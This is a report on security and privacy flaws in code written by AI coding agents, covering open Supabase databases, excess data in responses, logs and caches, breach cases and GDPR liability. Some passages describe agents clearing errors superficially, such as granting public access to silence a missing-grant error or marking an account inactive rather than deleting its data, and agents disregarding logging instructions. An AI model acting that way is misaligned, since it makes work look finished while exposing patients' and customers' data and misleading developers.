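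The flaw also doesn't fit well in the CVE register, because a CVE record usually concerns a product that the supplier can repair with an update. Lovable could improve its agent, but that would not fix the sites the agent had already built, because each has its own database and policies.

In February 2026, a researcher claimed that an application built with Lovable had exposed the data of more than 18,000 users. Teachers used the application to write exam questions and manage grades. Rankiteo's *Supabase and Lovable*, a summary of the case, lists missing row-level security and missing role checks among the causes. Attackers could delete accounts and change grades without logging in. Some of the access logic was also inverted, which switching on row-level security would not necessarily fix.

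### What UpGuard found in 300,000 websites

The largest measurement is *Everything Everywhere: Systemic Data Exposure in Supabase Apps*, which the security company UpGuard published on 23 September 2026. UpGuard found 16,326 Supabase databases with tables that anyone could read. According to Abbi Labs, a company that sells security scans of AI-built applications, 9,104 of them appeared to hold personal data.

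Antipov (2026), in *ИИ собрал приложение, но забыл закрыть базу*, describes how the researchers gathered about 300,000 domains that showed signs of using Supabase, then searched each website's public code for the database's address and public key. They used these to request a table called `users`, a very common name. If no such table existed, the error message sometimes included the name of another table they could reach.

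UpGuard mostly examined table structures and column names instead of downloading the contents of every database, so the figure of 9,104 largely counts databases whose column names point to personal data. Some of those tables could be empty or filled with test records. A smaller share of the databases had columns for passwords or login tokens, and a few had columns that seemed to be for bank card details.

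The researchers looked more closely at several databases and found real data. A service for creators of adult content had records on 65,467 users, including names, dates of birth and details from identity documents, along with more than 100,000 private messages. A parking company's database covered over 100,000 customers, with their number plates, visits and staff notes about them. The database of a business that helps people move to Canada contained 884 passwords in plain text. UpGuard notified the owners wherever it confirmed a substantial exposure.

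The 16,326 databases amount to about 5% of the domains, and the 9,104 to about 3%. These proportions are rough because several domains can share one database. The method probably missed many leaks. For example, it would have missed a clinic product whose main table was called `patients` unless an error message mentioned that table. It also used only the public key, without logging in, so it could not have found a policy that lets any logged-in receptionist see every clinic's invoices. That mistake may well be the more likely one in a SaaS product with many tenants, because developers tend to notice when a page works without a login.

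### What Crissy Field found in Lovable projects

Crissy Field, a security firm in Hamburg, studied Lovable projects with the German business newspaper Handelsblatt. The results appeared in November 2026 as *Lovable: Many Apps Expose Sensitive Data*. According to Cornelißen, the firm found 159,041 Lovable projects in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for December 2025 to September 2026, and then examined the 34,545 that stored their data in Supabase.

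Of these, 24,664 sent database rows to a visitor's browser when the page first loaded, before any login. On 7,403 sites, the rows included email addresses from a total of 10,560 tables. Examples include a forum with over 80,000 user profiles and a collection of more than 200,000 chat messages.

News reports cited different numbers from the same study. MovilZona's *Grave problema de seguridad* (2026) described all 24,664 as applications with open databases. *Tausende Lovable-Apps legen Nutzerdaten ohne Login offen* (Dobler, 2026) cited the 7,403 sites with readable email addresses, and *Lovable AI Data Leak* (Ganglani, 2026) put the number leaking sensitive data at about 4,000.

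The figure of 24,664 is a poor measure of leaks because some sites are meant to send database rows to visitors who haven't logged in. A shop that keeps its product list in Supabase, for example, sends rows on the first page load. The 7,403 sites, which make up 21% of the Supabase projects, are more worrying, but some of the email addresses will be ones that people meant to publish, such as a shop's contact address. Customers' email addresses are hardly ever meant to be public, but a program that recognises email addresses can't distinguish a table of customers from a table of public contacts.

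The count could also be too low. A page fetches only what it needs to display, so a first page load won't reveal an open table that the site uses only after login. The clinic's invoices would normally be in such a table.

The tests behind Crissy Field's 21% and UpGuard's 3% are too different to show that Lovable's sites are seven times as likely to leak data as the average Supabase site. UpGuard mostly requested a table with one particular name, while Crissy Field recorded any email address that arrived with the page. A third scan, by xyborg, collected 20,052 web addresses from five directories where independent developers announce new products, and reported exposures on 2,217 domains, or 11%. That count depends on xyborg's own definition of an exposure, and people who run such scans have an interest in finding problems.

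### How much of this code AI agents wrote

Every project in Crissy Field's study came from Lovable, so an AI agent wrote most of the code, although some owners will have edited it. Nobody knows how much of UpGuard's sample is AI-written. *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the researchers blame applications that coding agents designed, but Antipov says only that developers had built some of the misconfigured applications with AI assistants.

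Knight (2026) reports in *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance* that agents now create 60% of new Supabase databases. That figure can't be used to estimate the share of AI-written applications among the 16,326, because UpGuard's websites were already online by September and some of them must be years old. Many of the databases that agents create may also be experiments that never reach a public website.

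Neither study has a comparison group of similar applications written by hand. They show that many databases are open, and Crissy Field's results show that this is common in AI-built applications, but they can't show how many of the same mistakes human developers would have made with the same tools. People were making these mistakes too. In the discussion that followed xyborg's scan in January 2026, Supabase's chief executive described users who switch row-level security off or write a policy that lets everything through.

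### How Lovable and Supabase responded

Lovable scans applications for security problems before publication and has proposed suspending insecure ones. A scan can easily detect that row-level security is off, and it can flag a policy that is always true. It is much harder for a scan to detect a policy that is wrong only for a particular product, such as one that lets every physiotherapist read every patient's notes.

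Suspending a website takes it offline but doesn't close a database that another company hosts. Anyone who has saved the database's address and public key can keep querying it until somebody changes its access policies or shuts it down.

Supabase has changed its defaults several times. Reviewing its 2025 security work, Supabase (2026) admitted that row-level security can be complex for developers new to it, and described most of that year's changes as safer defaults and better tools. Tables created through its control panel now have row-level security on by default, but Antipov warns that tables created by other routes, including the routes AI agents use, may bypass the panel's settings. According to its *Changelog*, Supabase stopped giving holders of the public key a full description of a project's tables in spring 2026, and in April it added a tool that lets developers run a query as any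 role and see which policies apply.

The most important change, described in Supabase's *Tables not exposed to Data and GraphQL API automatically* (2026), is that a new table cannot be reached through the Data API until someone explicitly grants a role access to it. Developers could choose this setting from 28 April 2026, and from 30 May it gradually became the default for new projects. Supabase scheduled it for all existing projects on 30 October, and Abbi Labs confirms that it has applied since then.

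Supabase says it made the change because a person used to review each new table and switch on row-level security. Agents and scripts now create tables too, often with nobody checking the result. A forgotten step left the table open to the internet under the old default, but now it makes the table unreachable and breaks the feature, which a developer will notice.

An agent will also notice a missing grant, which may limit the benefit of requiring one. When a grant is missing, the Data API returns an error message with the exact SQL needed to fix it, such as a command that lets the `anon` role read the table. Supabase presents this as an advantage because agents can correct themselves. But if row-level security is off, an agent that runs only the suggested command will clear the error and open the table to everyone with the public key. Supabase tells developers to treat the grant, row-level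 security and the policies as a single unit, and it offers instructions for agents that include the grant. However, only the missing grant produces an error, so the page will still work if the agent grants access but forgets row-level security and the policies.

The change also does not apply to existing tables, which keep their old grants because revoking those grants would have broken many working applications. The databases that UpGuard found in September therefore remain readable unless their owners have restricted access.

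## How generated code collects, returns and keeps more personal data than it should

A product can authorize every request correctly and still mishandle personal data. If the clinic product's ownership checks and row-level security work, a receptionist at clinic 7 can open only clinic 7's records. But the code may still send the receptionist's browser far more patient data than the page needs, copy patients' details into a log, or keep them for years after the patients have left.

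These errors break the principle of data minimisation, a legal duty under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to collect, use and keep only the personal data that a purpose requires. Developers rarely mention it when they ask for a feature, and ordinary tests don't cover it because the feature works just as well with too much data.

### Responses that contain the whole record

A developer asks the agent to show the patient's name at the top of the appointment page. The agent might write this endpoint:

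```python
@app.get("/api/patients/<int:patient_id>")
@login_required
def get_patient(patient_id):
    return db.fetch_one(
        "SELECT * FROM patients WHERE id = ? AND clinic_id = ?",
        [patient_id, current_user.clinic_id])
```

The ownership check is correct, but the asterisk fetches every column. The response therefore includes the patient's date of birth and home address, as well as clinical notes that the receptionist may have no right to read. The page displays only the name, so a test that checks for the name passes. If somebody later adds a column for diagnoses, the endpoint will return those too, without any change to its code.

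The correct query names the columns it needs, such as `first_name, last_name`. A useful test fails if the response contains any field that isn't on a short list of permitted ones.

*API 03:2023*, a guide to one of OWASP's categories of API risk, describes the same pattern, in which the server returns whole stored objects and relies on the frontend to filter them. In *The Tragedy of Convenience*, Danish, Acharya and colleagues (2026) often found it when they studied private links that companies send by text message, such as a link to an insurance quote. They identified 177 services that showed personal data to anyone with the link, and 76 of these sent more personal data than the page displayed. For example, one page in DiMOrder, a restaurant ordering system, showed only a delivery address, but the server's response contained the whole order, including contact details and the driver's number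 plate.

The 76 services are 43% of the sample, but that rate does not apply to the web in general, because all 177 services in the sample had failed to protect their links. The text messages date from April 2024 or earlier, so people probably wrote most of the services' code. Three of the services used GraphQL, which lets a frontend request only the fields it needs, but still requested complete profiles or orders.

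### Personal data in logs and error messages

Bookings sometimes fail, and a developer asks the agent to add error handling. It might write:

```python
except Exception as e:
    logger.error(f"Booking failed: {request.json} {e}")
    return {"error": str(e)}, 500
```

`request.json` holds everything the patient typed, including their phone number and the reason for the visit. The code copies all of this into the log whenever a booking fails, and support staff and outside contractors may be able to search that log. The last line also sends the raw error to the browser, and a database error can include data from the row that caused it. The test submits a faulty booking and passes because it gets an error back. A safer version logs the type of error and a random reference number, and shows the user only the reference number.

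People make these mistakes too. *Towards Secure Logging* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects 101 logging flaws from 63 open-source projects. In 43 of them, the code failed to mask sensitive details or masked them badly. Another 38 exposed sensitive information directly, including 11 that logged users' private data. In Apache Hive, a data-processing system, some error messages contained the row the program was processing. Hive also had code that removed confidential text from queries, but it ran after the query was logged. A reviewer who saw that code could easily have assumed that the log was safe.

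When Yuan and colleagues tested eight language models on identifying the flaws, none identified more than 25% of the cases of missing masking. The result probably understates what current models can do, since the eight included small and older ones such as GPT-4.1-nano. A model also got no credit if it flagged the sensitive data but assigned it to a neighbouring category of flaw.

It is unclear whether agents log more personal data than people do. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,550 pull requests by agents with 3,276 by people, but did not measure how much personal data the log lines contained. In the typical project, agents changed logging code slightly less often than people. Where both changed it, agents made about 30% more logging changes per thousand lines, largely because their pull requests were smaller.

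More worryingly, they found that agents followed the logging instruction in only 5 of the 15 pull requests where the task description contained one. In 36 others, the request for more logging was in a standing instruction file in the repository, and agents complied in 3, though some may never have received the file. A clinic company that writes "never log patient details" in such a file should still check the logs.

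### Transfers to analytics, email and model providers

Suppose the company wants to know which pages staff use most, and the agent adds an analytics provider's standard script to every page. The page titles already include patients' names so that receptionists can find the right browser tab. The script collects page titles and URLs, so the provider now receives "Anna Kowalska, physiotherapy", even though the new code doesn't refer to patients' names. The developer sees page views in the analytics dashboard and considers the task done.

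This has happened on much larger products. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) reports that third-party trackers on ChatGPT and Grok collected the context of users' conversations. Such scripts were developed for ordinary websites, where page titles and addresses describe articles or goods for sale. The clinic product should use a fixed title such as "Patient record" and report a general address such as `/patients/:id`, or leave the script off these pages.

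Email services raise a similar problem. An agent asked to send appointment reminders might write this:

```python
email.send("reminder", to=patient.email, data=patient.to_dict())
```

The reminder uses only the patient's first name and the appointment time, so it looks right when it arrives. But `to_dict()` converts the whole patient record, and the email provider receives all of it. The correct code passes only the fields that the message uses. The test has to inspect what the server sends to the provider, because the extra fields don't appear in the email.

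The company that runs the agent's model is another outside recipient of personal data. If a booking fails for one patient and the agent can query the live database, it may fetch that patient's row to find the cause. The row then goes to the model provider as part of the agent's context, unless the model runs on the clinic company's own machines. *Can You Trust Your Copilot?* (AL-Maamari, 2025) compared the mid-2025 policies of five coding assistants and found that four left it to users to keep secrets and personal data out of their prompts. Business subscriptions had better terms, often including a promise not to retain prompts or train models on them. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that sending code to outside services also makes it harder to comply with rules on where data may be stored and when it must be erased. For most debugging, a database of invented patients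 is enough. If a bug depends on a real record, the developer can mask the personal fields first. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) found that more capable models can still give useful answers after more of the personal data is removed.

### Caches that serve one user's page to another

The list of today's appointments loads slowly, so a developer asks the agent to speed it up. A cache, which stores a finished response and reuses it, is the obvious solution:

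```python
@app.get("/api/today")
@login_required
@cache.cached(timeout=300)
def todays_appointments():
    return db.fetch_all(
        "SELECT time, patient_name FROM appointments "
        "WHERE clinic_id = ? AND day = ?",
        [current_user.clinic_id, today()])
```

The third line caches the response for 300 seconds under the address `/api/today`, which is the same for every clinic. If a receptionist at clinic 7 opens the page at 8:00 and one at clinic 12 opens it at 8:02, the second receptionist sees clinic 7's patients. The login check runs both times, but the query, which has the right ownership condition, runs only the first time. Row-level security can't help because the second request never reaches the database.

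A test with one account will pass and show that the second request is faster. The leak is also hard to reproduce, since it depends on who opened the page in the previous five minutes. The remedy is to file each response under the user as well as the address:

```python
@cache.cached(timeout=300,
              key_prefix=lambda: f"today:{current_user.id}")
```

Many products also use a content delivery network, which keeps copies of pages on servers closer to users. The response needs a header such as `Cache-Control: private`, which tells shared caches not to store it. A proper test logs in as two clinics within the five minutes and compares the responses they receive.

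### Deleted accounts that leave copies behind

If a developer asks for a "delete account" button for patients, the agent might delete the patient's row from the `users` table and log them out. The test creates an account, deletes it and tries to log in again, and the login fails as it should.

Deleting a patient's row from the `users` table may remove little more than their email address and password. Their name and phone number are in `patients`, the reasons for their visits are in `appointments`, and their referral letters are in a separate file store. The email provider has its own copies, and last night's backup has nearly everything. The database may also block the deletion because other tables refer to the row. An agent can clear that error by marking the account as inactive, which blocks the login but deletes no data.

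To build account deletion correctly, a developer first lists every place that holds patients' data and decides how to handle each. Deleting everything could also be wrong, because a clinic may have to keep invoices and medical notes for a fixed period. Removing one patient from a backup is usually impractical, so the company can let backups expire on a schedule and keep a minimal list of deleted accounts, so that it can delete them again if it restores an old backup. To test the feature, a developer can create a fake patient with an unusual surname, delete the account, and search every table and file store for that name.

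### A measurement from Android apps

The closest measurement of these errors in generated code comes from phone apps. In *Many a Little Makes a Mickle*, Liao and Xing (2026) studied 1,114 open-source Android apps and identified ten practices that affect how much data an app handles. They then wrote 30 prompts, three for each practice, describing what an app should do, such as show the weather at the user's location. They gave the prompts to three models and to Cursor, a coding agent, and used program analysis and manual checks to count the risky instances in the results.

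| Risky practice | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching more data than needed | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Sending out more data than needed | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Logging sensitive data | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Keeping data with no expiry or clean-up | 1 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Leaving phone backups unrestricted | 20 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| The other five practices combined | 13 | 13 | 19 | 15 |
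| Total | 46 | 57 | 59 | 57 |

Backups account for nearly half of each total. Android can back up an app's data automatically unless the developer restricts this, so a model makes the mistake by leaving out a configuration file. Web products have no equivalent setting. The other five practices mostly concern phone permissions, fingerprints and the storage of keys on the device, and also have limited relevance here.

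The first four rows apply much better to server code, because fetching every column or logging a user's input works the same way there. They total 12 to 16 instances per 30 apps. The consequences on a server could be worse, since a phone app mostly handles the phone owner's data while the clinic product holds the records of thousands of patients. The study provides no evidence of how often agents write a cache that mixes up tenants.

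Liao and Xing then added their own coding guidelines to the prompts, and the number of mistakes fell to zero for all three models and Cursor. This shows the models could avoid the mistakes when told exactly what to avoid. However, the guidelines and the checks came from the same list of ten practices, so the models had in effect been given the test criteria in advance. For the clinic product, somebody would still have to write down which fields a receptionist needs.

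The paper also concludes that models amplify bad habits in existing code, but the evidence for this is weak. About 46% of 9,875 popular Android apps left backups unrestricted, compared with 20 to 28 of the 30 generated apps. The popular apps all had at least ten million downloads and did different things from the generated ones, so the two groups aren't directly comparable.

### How little is known about generated web products

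There is little direct evidence on generated web code. No one seems to have published a count of how often agent-written code in web products returns excess fields, logs personal data or keeps copies after a deletion.

Privacy International's *Bad Vibes* describes a small test in which an experienced developer used AI tools to build several programs, including a web application where people record their medication, blood pressure and anxiety scores. The main features worked, but the application gave administrators access to users' aggregated data by default. Privacy International considered this a failure to protect private medical information from the people running the service. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how often generated code has this problem.

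Studies of generated web code usually look for security flaws rather than excessive use of personal data. *Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Web API Backends* (Khan, 2026) tested server code from three models and found missing ownership checks and updates that accepted forbidden fields. A tester can prove such a flaw by reading or changing a record that should be off limits. To judge whether a field is excessive, the tester must first decide what the feature needs, which is harder to automate. *GDPR-Bench-Android* (2025) has more than 1,900 labelled examples of code that violates the GDPR, but it covers Android and tests tools that detect violations.

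Asking an AI assistant for privacy advice may not fill the gap. Horstmann, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *I need to learn better searching tactics for privacy policy laws*, gave 30 software professionals a description of a fitness app with ten privacy problems, such as a missing retention period and the use of health data for advertising. The participants liked ChatGPT's clear answers, but the advice was often generic and missed problems specific to the app. They used ChatGPT-4, and newer models may do better.

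## What follows for people and companies when personal data is exposed

A software company can usually reverse the effects of a bug, but it cannot undo the exposure of personal data. If the clinic product charges a patient twice, the company corrects the code and refunds the money. If the product shows invoice 1043 to a receptionist at the wrong clinic, correcting the query prevents a repeat, but the receptionist has already read about a stranger's treatment and may have saved a copy. The patient can change a leaked password but not a date of birth or a diagnosis.

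Data-access errors also affect more people than most bugs do. For example, a patient search with no condition on `clinic_id` exposes every clinic's patients, even at clinics whose staff have never opened the search page.

In January 2025, an attacker gained access to data on more than 2.1 million people held by Sportadmin, whose software Swedish sports clubs use to manage their members. *Administrative fine against Sportadmin* (2026), a notice from Sweden's data protection authority (IMY), describes the victims as mainly children and young people. Most of them did not choose the software, and a parent whose child joins a football club can hardly negotiate over it. The attacker published the data on the darknet, including identity numbers, some health information and details of people whose personal data the state keeps confidential. IMY found that Sportadmin had known about weaknesses for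 a long time and had no system for detecting intrusions as they happened. It did not attribute the breach to a missing access check.

A missing access check makes detection harder still, because reading another clinic's invoice through a working endpoint looks like ordinary use.

### The OpenReview breach of November 2025

Each academic conference that uses OpenReview, the peer-review platform, is in effect a tenant. At conferences with anonymous review, authors don't know who is reviewing their paper, and the area chairs, who oversee the reviews, are anonymous too. In a statement quoted by the software company Atoms, OpenReview traced the breach to an endpoint for searching user profiles, which gave unauthorized people the identities of authors, reviewers and area chairs.

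The machine-learning conference ICLR learned of the flaw at 10:09 on 27 November, and OpenReview fixed it 61 minutes later. About an hour after the fix, ICLR heard that a dataset of the names was already circulating. It covered more than 10,000 papers, or 45% of the conference's papers. In its retrospective, ICLR said the flaw had appeared three weeks before the mass download. It had received reports that people may have been exploiting the flaw since 11 November.

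One person posted public comments identifying the reviewers of 600 papers. Outsiders were responsible for much of the harassment and attempted bribery mentioned earlier. Some authors and reviewers also apparently tried to collude. ICLR had the known public copies of the dataset taken down by 1 December, but nobody can tell how many private copies remain.

The conference could restore its own records. ICLR froze the discussion, returned reviews and scores to their state before the discussion began, and gave every paper a new area chair. This probably erased some score changes that reviewers had made for good reasons. The new area chairs had to read the discussion and judge where it would have led. Acceptance decisions later followed reviewers' opinions much as in earlier years, which ICLR took as a sign that the approach had worked. That is reassuring about the conference as a whole, but it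 can't show that each paper got a fair decision.

Resetting the scores did not help the people whose names had leaked. Duarte and colleagues point out that the organizers could no longer establish which reviews someone had influenced and could not restore anonymity. A junior researcher who criticized a senior colleague's paper may now have to work with someone who knows they did so.

In its statement *Reaffirming our Code of Conduct*, NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, describes the exposure of identities across many conferences in the field.

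ICLR's accounts of the incident do not indicate that AI wrote the faulty endpoint. The breach is therefore evidence of the damage this kind of flaw can cause, but not of how often coding agents produce it.

### What the GDPR requires of the code

The GDPR divides responsibility between two roles. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. For patients' records, each clinic is normally a controller and the company that makes the clinic product is its processor. These are the articles that most affect the code:

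| Article | Whom it binds | Main duty | In the clinic product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Controller | Use only the data a purpose requires, keep it no longer than necessary and protect it from unauthorized access | The appointment page receives a patient's name instead of the whole record |
| 25 | Controller | Build data protection into the design and the default settings | Nobody can read a new table until someone writes an access policy |
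| 28 | Both | Sign a contract under which the processor follows documented instructions and brings in other processors only with permission | The company gets the clinics' authorization before it sends patient records to a model provider |
| 32 | Both | Take security measures that suit the risk, and test them regularly | A test logs in at one clinic and requests another clinic's invoice |
| 33 | Both | The processor tells the controller about a breach without undue delay, and the controller tells the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless a risk to people is unlikely | The company alerts the clinics, and each clinic reports to its regulator |
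| 34 | Controller | Tell the people concerned if the breach is likely to put them at high risk | The clinics write to their patients |

Article 25 requires that, by default, personal data not be accessible "without the individual's intervention to an indefinite number of natural persons". An invoice table that anyone with the public key can read, as in the open databases described earlier, allows almost exactly this kind of access.

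The excess fields and leftover copies described earlier may breach Article 5's limits on using and keeping data even if nobody has broken in.

Article 32 of the GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk to people, taking into account the state of the art and the cost of the measures. In December 2023, in a case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax authority, the EU's Court of Justice held that a breach does not by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the controller has to prove it was appropriate. The makers of a clinic product would find it much easier to prove this with a record of tests in which one tenant tried to open another's data.

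People can claim compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR for financial loss and for non-material damage such as distress. Under the Bulgarian judgment, a well-founded fear of misuse can qualify, even if no one has yet misused the data. Article 83 limits fines to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover for breaches of the duties in Articles 25 to 39, and to €20 million or 4% for breaches of the basic principles in Article 5, whichever is higher in each case. A missing ownership check can fall under either limit.

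### Fines for missing access checks

In February 2024, the Spanish online bank EVO Banco changed an endpoint that its website used to sign up new customers. The change accidentally removed the access control, so the endpoint answered requests from people with no valid login. The bank's tests checked that the endpoint returned the requested data, but not that it refused people who had no right to it, so the faulty change passed the normal approval process. The trade publication PPC Land gives a detailed account of the decision by Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD.

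Between 23 and 27 March, the endpoint received 5,473,299 requests, an average of about 13 a second, and 1,275,463 of them returned personal data. The bank didn't notice until 8 April, when an outside monitoring service found a forum post advertising the database. The attacker then demanded a ransom and, when the bank refused, published details of 958 customers and four employees.

The bank first reported that only basic details, such as names and identity numbers, had leaked. A forensic investigation found that the endpoint, which was for signing up new customers, had also returned bank account numbers, tax declarations and monthly incomes. The records included those of former customers, whose data the bank had kept in a blocked state. There was little obvious reason for a sign-up endpoint to return all of this data.

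The AEPD proposed a fine of €400,000, out of a legal maximum of €54.4 million, for a breach of the security principle in Article 5. Bankinter, which had since absorbed EVO Banco, paid €240,000 after discounts for admitting responsibility and paying early. That is about 19 cents for each of the 1,275,049 people affected.

Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, fined the insurer Trygg-Hansa 35 million kronor, or about 54 kronor per exposed customer. The company sent people links to insurance quotes, and anyone who changed a few digits in a document's address could open another customer's document without logging in. The flaw exposed the data of 650,000 customers, including detailed health information, from October 2018 to February 2021. IMY concluded that the flaw was so basic that the company should have been able to find it before launching the system.

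Many more people can have their data exposed than are confirmed to have had it opened. According to CyberMaterial, IMY confirmed that someone had opened another Trygg-Hansa customer's data in at least 202 cases. Trygg-Hansa's fine was still more than ten times EVO Banco's, although about half as many people were exposed. Much of the difference may be because the Trygg-Hansa exposure included health data and lasted more than two years, but national practice probably matters too.

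Smaller organizations have received much smaller fines. In Enforcement Tracker's database of GDPR penalties, the entry *Altex Romania S.R.L* records a €10,000 fine against a retailer whose app showed users other people's invoices and addresses. The retailer had also failed to tell the people affected. Enforcement Tracker also reports that Slovenia's regulator imposed a €13,491 fine in March 2026 because anyone could open health records by guessing a six-digit number. At the rate of the EVO Banco requests, a script could try all one million possible numbers in about 22 hours.

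In the EVO Banco and Trygg-Hansa cases, the regulators considered what data the software exposed and whether the company should have caught the error, and neither question depends on whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

### Whether the duties changed in 2026

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify several digital laws. Controllers would have 96 hours instead of 72 to notify the regulator of a breach, and the duty to notify would focus on higher-risk breaches, according to the European Parliament's summary of the proposal, *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*.

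Neither change had become law by early December 2026. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) explains that negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament has its own position. The Parliament paused its work after a split in its largest political group, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a news item from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv. In November, Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) confirmed that every existing right and duty still applied.

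The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, which would have removed some records from the law's scope. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states rejected this change and kept the current definition.

The law firm White & Case (2026) expects the longer deadline to make very little difference to most companies, because first reports are always sketchy and the details follow later. The higher threshold, which would require companies to notify the regulator only of high-risk breaches, could matter more. EVO Banco initially rated its breach as low risk and decided not to tell its customers. It did notify the AEPD, which disagreed with the rating and, five days later, ordered the bank to warn them. Under the higher threshold, the bank's mistaken rating might have kept the AEPD from learning of the breach, at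 least until the police or a customer reported it.

### Who answers for code that an agent wrote

An AI agent can be neither a controller nor a processor under the GDPR, because both must be people or organizations. Responsibility therefore falls on the organizations involved.

The clinic remains responsible to its patients even though it has never seen the code. It must report breaches, answer patients' claims and choose a processor that offers sufficient guarantees. If the clinic and the software company are both responsible for the same damage, a patient can claim the full amount from either, and whichever pays can recover the other's share. The clinic avoids liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible.

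A software company has its own security duty, and regulators can fine it as well as its customers. CNIL's *Data security* (2025) reports that the French data protection authority fined Nexpublica, which makes software for social services, €1.7 million. Users of a portal had found that they could open other people's documents, in a system that held information about disabilities. Nexpublica's customers reported the breaches in November 2022, and the regulator then investigated the company. Nexpublica already knew of the flaws from several audits but fixed them only after the breaches. A SaaS company that runs a security scanner on agent-written code and ignores the warnings could likewise be fined.

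A SaaS company can also become a controller of its customers' data by using it for its own purposes. The CNIL fined Optimove, a marketing supplier to the music service Deezer, €1 million. According to PPC Land, Optimove had copied Deezer's data to improve its own services, which was outside Deezer's instructions. A company that copies patients' records into a test database so that an agent can improve the company's product would take a similar risk.

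A company is unlikely to avoid a fine by blaming the agent. In its *Deutsche Wohnen* judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice held that a regulator must show intent or negligence before it can fine a controller, but need not show that management knew about the infringement. Deploying agent-written access rules that no one has read or tested looks like evidence of negligence.

The agent's vendor is usually the hardest party to hold responsible. If the agent never receives patients' records, its vendor is neither a controller nor a processor of those records. If the agent reads live records while debugging, the vendor will typically become a further processor, and the SaaS company stays fully liable to the clinics for the vendor's performance. AI vendors' standard terms commonly make customers responsible for checking the output and limit the vendor's liability, so a SaaS company may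 recover little of its loss. Lovable took a similar position in the dispute over its sites.

A clinic owner who builds an invoicing website with an AI application builder is the data controller and, in effect, also the developer, with no software company to share the work. The database host is a processor with its own security duties, but it doesn't know which patients' records each user should see.

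Regulators have published little guidance on these questions. In February 2026, according to PPC Land, the AEPD published a guide to agentic AI and the GDPR, but it covers the use of agents to process personal data, not the quality of the code they write. *AI Coding Assistants* (2024), from the French and German cybersecurity agencies, addresses generated code more directly and advises developers to check it, but neither agency enforces the GDPR.

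### EU product law and hosted software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including software supplied as a service. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the manufacturer was negligent.

The directive is still of limited use to someone whose data has leaked, because it covers only death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Its recitals state that a privacy infringement alone does not trigger liability. A patient who developed a diagnosed anxiety disorder after a leak might have a claim, but one who was merely embarrassed would have to rely on the GDPR.

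The directive also makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product. It is unsettled whether this could include the vendor of a coding agent. The clinic product contains code the agent wrote, but the agent itself is more like a machine tool in a factory than a part of the goods.

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU, and most of its duties apply from 11 December 2027. The requirements include protection from unauthorized access, secure default settings and data minimisation, which correspond closely to the errors described so far. However, the act generally doesn't cover a service that people use only through a browser. It does cover remote processing that a product depends on, if the product's manufacturer designed that processing or had it designed. If the clinic company also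 publishes a phone app for patients, the act would probably cover the server endpoints that the app needs.

### Enforcement in the United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR. Instead, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brings cases against unfair or deceptive business practices, including poor security and false promises about it. In 2011, it settled with Lookout Services, which sold a web product that helped employers check workers' eligibility to work. An employee of one customer had bypassed the login by typing a fairly simple address into a browser and reached a database with the Social Security numbers of about 37,000 people. Lookout paid no fine, but had to set up a security programme and undergo independent audits every other year for 20 years. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of its general rules, but it can for breaching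 a settlement order.

Health data has stronger protection. A company that handles patient records for an American clinic has direct security duties under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. The clinic must tell patients about a breach without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering it.

Every US state also has its own breach notification law. Many of these laws cover only listed kinds of data, such as a name combined with a Social Security or bank account number, so a leak that would count as a breach under the GDPR may not require a notice. California also lets residents claim damages set by law when certain data leaks because of inadequate security. The original range was $100 to $750 per person per incident, and claimants don't have to prove a financial loss. At $100 each, successful claims by 10,000 people would cost a company $1 million, about four times what Bankinter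 paid over a breach that affected more than a million people.

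## Why coding agents leave out security rules and copy existing flaws

A developer at the clinic company asks a coding agent to "let patients download their invoices as PDFs." Patients may download only their own invoices, but the developer finds this too obvious to spell out, so the word "their" is the only sign of the access rule in the request.

The agent searches the repository and finds the endpoint that receptionists use to read an invoice. Its query has the condition `clinic_id = ?`, which is right for staff. The agent copies the query without adding the `patient_id` condition that patients' accounts need, so a patient at clinic 7 can download every invoice from that clinic.

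The best evidence on how agents lose such rules comes from Deng and colleagues, who traced the causes of 1,186 vulnerabilities they had found in 200 live vibe-coded applications. For each flaw, two researchers separately read the vulnerable code, the commits that produced it and any nearby comments, and described in their own words how the flaw arose. They merged these descriptions into eight failure modes in three classes. In knowledge defects (63.4% of the flaws), the agent or the user failed to recognise that a security measure was necessary. In objective defects (23.1%), making the product work took priority over making it safe. In memory defects (13.5%), a security measure that someone had already introduced or planned was later forgotten.

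| Failure mode | Class | Flaws | How it might look in the clinic product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden security rules | Knowledge | 658 (55.5%) | Nobody mentions who may open an invoice, and the code doesn't check |
| User-dependent security | Knowledge | 72 (6.1%) | The agent saves a database backup in the project folder and leaves it to the owner to keep it off GitHub |
| Hallucination | Knowledge | 13 (1.1%) | The code calls an encryption function that doesn't exist, and stores clinical notes unencrypted when the call fails |
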